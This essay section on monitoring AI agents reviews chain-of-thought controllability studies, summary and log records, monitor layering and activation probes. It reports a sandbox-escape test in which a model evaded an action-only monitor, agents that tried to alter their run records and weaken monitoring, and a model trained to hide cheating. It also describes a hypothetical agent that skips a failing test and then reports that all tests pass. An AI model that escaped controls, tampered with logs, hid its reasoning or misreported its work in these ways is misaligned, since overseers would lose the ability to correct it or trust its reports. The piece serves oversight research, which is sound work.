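Monitoring also depends on whether a model can deliberately control its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this ability, which it called CoT controllability. Researchers paired more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase, and measured how often the models followed them.

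All 13 models scored poorly, from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less control the longer they reasoned. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on math problems cut the score more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

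These instructions are only a stand-in for what matters, which is whether a model with bad goals could hide those goals. OpenAI calls the test an early warning because it doesn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. The effect could easily depend on what the training rewards, so this finding doesn't contradict the result for the small model. But it means developers can't count on reinforcement learning to keep this control low.

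AISI reported in December that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, this is still hard for them to sustain when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI's finding applies only to models explicitly instructed to do this, and AISI gives no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

Length probably helps the monitor for the same reason it hurts agents on long tasks. If a model had a 95% chance of following such an instruction through each 1,000 words, its chance of following it through 30,000 words would be 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%. Although an agent can fix a mistake in its code, it can't remove a token already in the log.

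AISI also tested monitors that saw only actions. It told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a prerelease version with its safety protections switched off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

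Models increasingly recognize such tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. In one prerelease test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

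OpenAI's model Astra reportedly uses loops, a technique TechCrunch called "recurrent depth" in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). This drew objections before OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026. In *Red Alert* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. He added that better monitoring might have prevented an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents were involved with the AI platform Hugging Face.

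OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, confirmed that monitorability had fallen. Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes this passage and predicts that, within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer work for the purpose OpenAI relies on it for. It also says that no backup plan looks promising.

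Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken internal monitoring, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

This evidence is biased because incidents are easier to discover when the reasoning reveals them, so a collection of known incidents will contain too many of that kind. Known incidents show that reading the chain still catches some serious misbehavior, but they can't show how much it misses.

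Critics and OpenAI thus agree that monitorability fell, but they disagree about whether enough remains and whether OpenAI should have accepted the loss. The new design may not be the main cause, since better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was also less monitorable than its predecessors.

Many researchers had expected models to become harder to monitor. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor said that overseers could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, but that this might become harder. In December, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than expected.

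### Training for more informative reasoning

A developer could try to reverse the decline by rewarding chains that help a monitor, but the model may then learn to satisfy the monitor instead of writing down what drives its behavior. OpenAI's policy is not to train directly on the chains of its leading models.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a reward that involves no monitor and no examples of bad behavior. It measures how much a chain helps to predict the output that follows. The model writes n chains for the same prompt x, each followed by an output. The reward for chain z<sub>i</sub> with output o<sub>i</sub> is

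r<sub>i</sub> = (1/|o<sub>i</sub>|) [ln P(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>i</sub>) − ln((1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> P(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>k</sub>))],

where |o<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in the output.

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three other chains. The average over all four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because reading this particular chain doesn't help predict the output. So a model that always gives the same answer gets no useful signal, however poor its reasoning is.

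The method also caps the reward, so that training concentrates on the least informative chains. A second rule limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain may drift from the original model's. This discourages the model from inventing a private code, since giving a chain a new meaning would change the outputs that follow it. The model can still get more reward by writing down the reasons for its usual behavior, or by changing both its reasoning and its behavior.

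Anwar and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter chains, which made them less complete. Another model rated the chains from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility, and the researchers took the geometric mean. The average on the GPQA-Diamond science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new reward then recovered part of the loss while keeping most of the savings in tokens:

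| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The loss was small to begin with, so recovering 56.3% of it on GPQA-Diamond means a gain of less than 0.2 points.

A harder test started from a small Qwen model whose earlier training had taught it to conceal cheating on programming tasks. A monitor read only its reasoning:

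| Version of the model | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the full method | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After the method without the limit on drift | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Rewarding longer chains instead raised detection only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. The version without the limit scores highest on OpenAI's measure, at 0.44 compared with 0.36 for the full method. But if 100 of 10,000 programs involved cheating, that version would catch 17 more of them than the full method and raise about 1,600 more false alarms. The full method is more useful when cheating is rare, although the monitor still misses most of it.

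The reward also helped when earlier training had not damaged the reasoning. In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that monitors then got better at predicting unsafe responses. These results show that developers can improve monitorability by training, at least in open models. Nobody has shown that the method would restore the monitorability that the largest models have lost, and it can't make a model write down a calculation it no longer needs to write.

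### Records of a task that spans many windows

Most of these tests use a single chain of thought. A long-running agent produces several kinds of record, and each can answer different questions:

| Record | What an overseer can learn from it | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Plans, doubts and reasons for a choice | Influences that took no computation |
| Actions and tool outputs | What the agent did and what it saw | Why it did it |
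| Memory files | What the agent chose to keep | Earlier versions of the notes |
| Summaries | What the agent knew at the start of a window | Rejected options and the sources of claims |

Summaries and memory files deserve close attention because they are the agent's only link to text that has left its window. To carry out a plan across several windows, the agent has to find the plan in a summary, a file or the effects of its earlier actions, or else come up with it again. The argument that a model must write therefore applies to windows as well as tokens. The argument fails if the system also passes on vectors that people can't read, as some experimental memories do.

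Monitoring the text can also miss tendencies that come from the model's training. These are stored in its weights, so they can reappear in every context window even if no note records them. An agent that always cuts corners when a test is slow may never mention this in its summaries.

A summary is also a poor substitute for the text it replaces. Researchers have trained models to write summaries that help the models finish a task, but this training doesn't reward keeping information that only an overseer would need. Anwar and colleagues saw monitorability fall when they shortened the chains of thought, and a summary usually removes far more. Summaries can also add claims that have no source.

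Suppose an agent skips a failing test in its second window because it thinks the test itself is faulty, and writes in its progress file that the tests are finished. In the fortieth window, it reports that all tests pass. That report agrees with the file and with every summary since. Only the log of the second window shows that a test failed and why the agent skipped it. An overseer would need that information to tell an honest mistake from a deception.

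Compaction removes old text from the agent's context, but the software can still save it elsewhere. A useful log would contain the exact text of every context window, including the reasoning, tool outputs and summaries, along with every version of each memory file and when the agent loaded it. The agent shouldn't be able to change this log, because OpenAI's agents have tried to alter theirs.

The text that agents write is easy to store. At about four bytes per token, the 13 million tokens that an average Navier–Stokes agent wrote would take up 52 megabytes. The text of all 10,000 agents would fit on a one-terabyte drive, though tool outputs and repeated prompts would take more space. Privacy is a better reason than storage to limit how long a company keeps logs, since they may contain customers' data.

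A full log also lets overseers ask the follow-up questions that worked in OpenAI's tests. Those questions relied on the model still having its original reasoning in context. After compaction the agent has only the summary, so it would answer a question about the second window from that summary. With the log, an overseer can load the old window into a copy of the model and ask the question there.

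### Reading millions of tokens

A model can read all of this, though no person could. If the agent has 100 billion active parameters and the monitor has 10 billion, reading everything takes about a tenth as much computation as writing it, not counting attention, but a smaller monitor will miss more. Guan and colleagues found that monitors improved when they reasoned for longer, and improved faster when they could see the agent's chain of thought.

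False alarms are a bigger problem. An agent that writes 13 million tokens fills 65 windows of 200,000 tokens. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, it has a 48% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>65</sup>) of flagging a harmless agent at least once. With 10,000 such agents, it would raise about 6,500 false alarms.

Developers can deal with this by adding layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers in its internal system. Activation probes, which read a model's internal vectors, come first, followed by a model that reviews the text, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. If a second layer correctly dismissed 99% of the 6,500 false alarms, about 65 would be left for closer inspection. But each layer can also dismiss real problems. If the first catches 80% of them and the second passes on 90% of those, the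 two layers together miss 28%.

A long task can give the monitor several chances to notice a problem. If signs of the problem appear in five windows and the monitor has a 50% chance of noticing them in each, it has a 97% chance of noticing them at least once. As with repeated reviews of a proof, this figure is correct only if the misses are independent.

Some problems, like the skipped test, are visible only when a reader compares windows. The log is too long for the monitor's context, so the monitor has to take notes, and these can lose information just as the agent's do. The monitor can cite in each note the part of the log that supports it, so that a later reviewer can check the original. It can also compare each of the agent's summaries with the window it replaced, and flag claims the window doesn't support and important events the summary omits. This takes one extra reading of each window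 and shows where the agent's account began to differ from what happened.

### What activations can add

A monitor can also use the network's activations, the vectors inside it, which may contain information that the model doesn't write down. The simplest tool is a probe. Given an activation vector v, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·v + b)</sup>),

where researchers have fitted the weights w and the number b on examples with and without some property, such as deception. For a vector of 8,192 numbers this takes about 8,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to the 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations of a forward pass. A developer can therefore run probes on every token and save the slower monitors for what they flag.

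A probe detects only what its training examples represent, and it outputs a number without an explanation. Other tools translate activations into text. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of neural networks, assessed these tools in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult but that translation into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

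For now, activations can supplement written reasoning but can't replace it. The two may also improve together. When Anwar and colleagues trained models to write more informative chains, probes also became better at predicting unsafe behavior.

Developers can't easily save activations. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, the keys and values alone would take about 4 terabytes for 13 million tokens. But the same model computes practically the same activations from the same tokens, so investigators who have the exact text and the original weights can recompute them for any part of a run. They could then apply a probe that didn't exist when the agent was working. They couldn't recompute the activations from a summary, because different text produces different activations.
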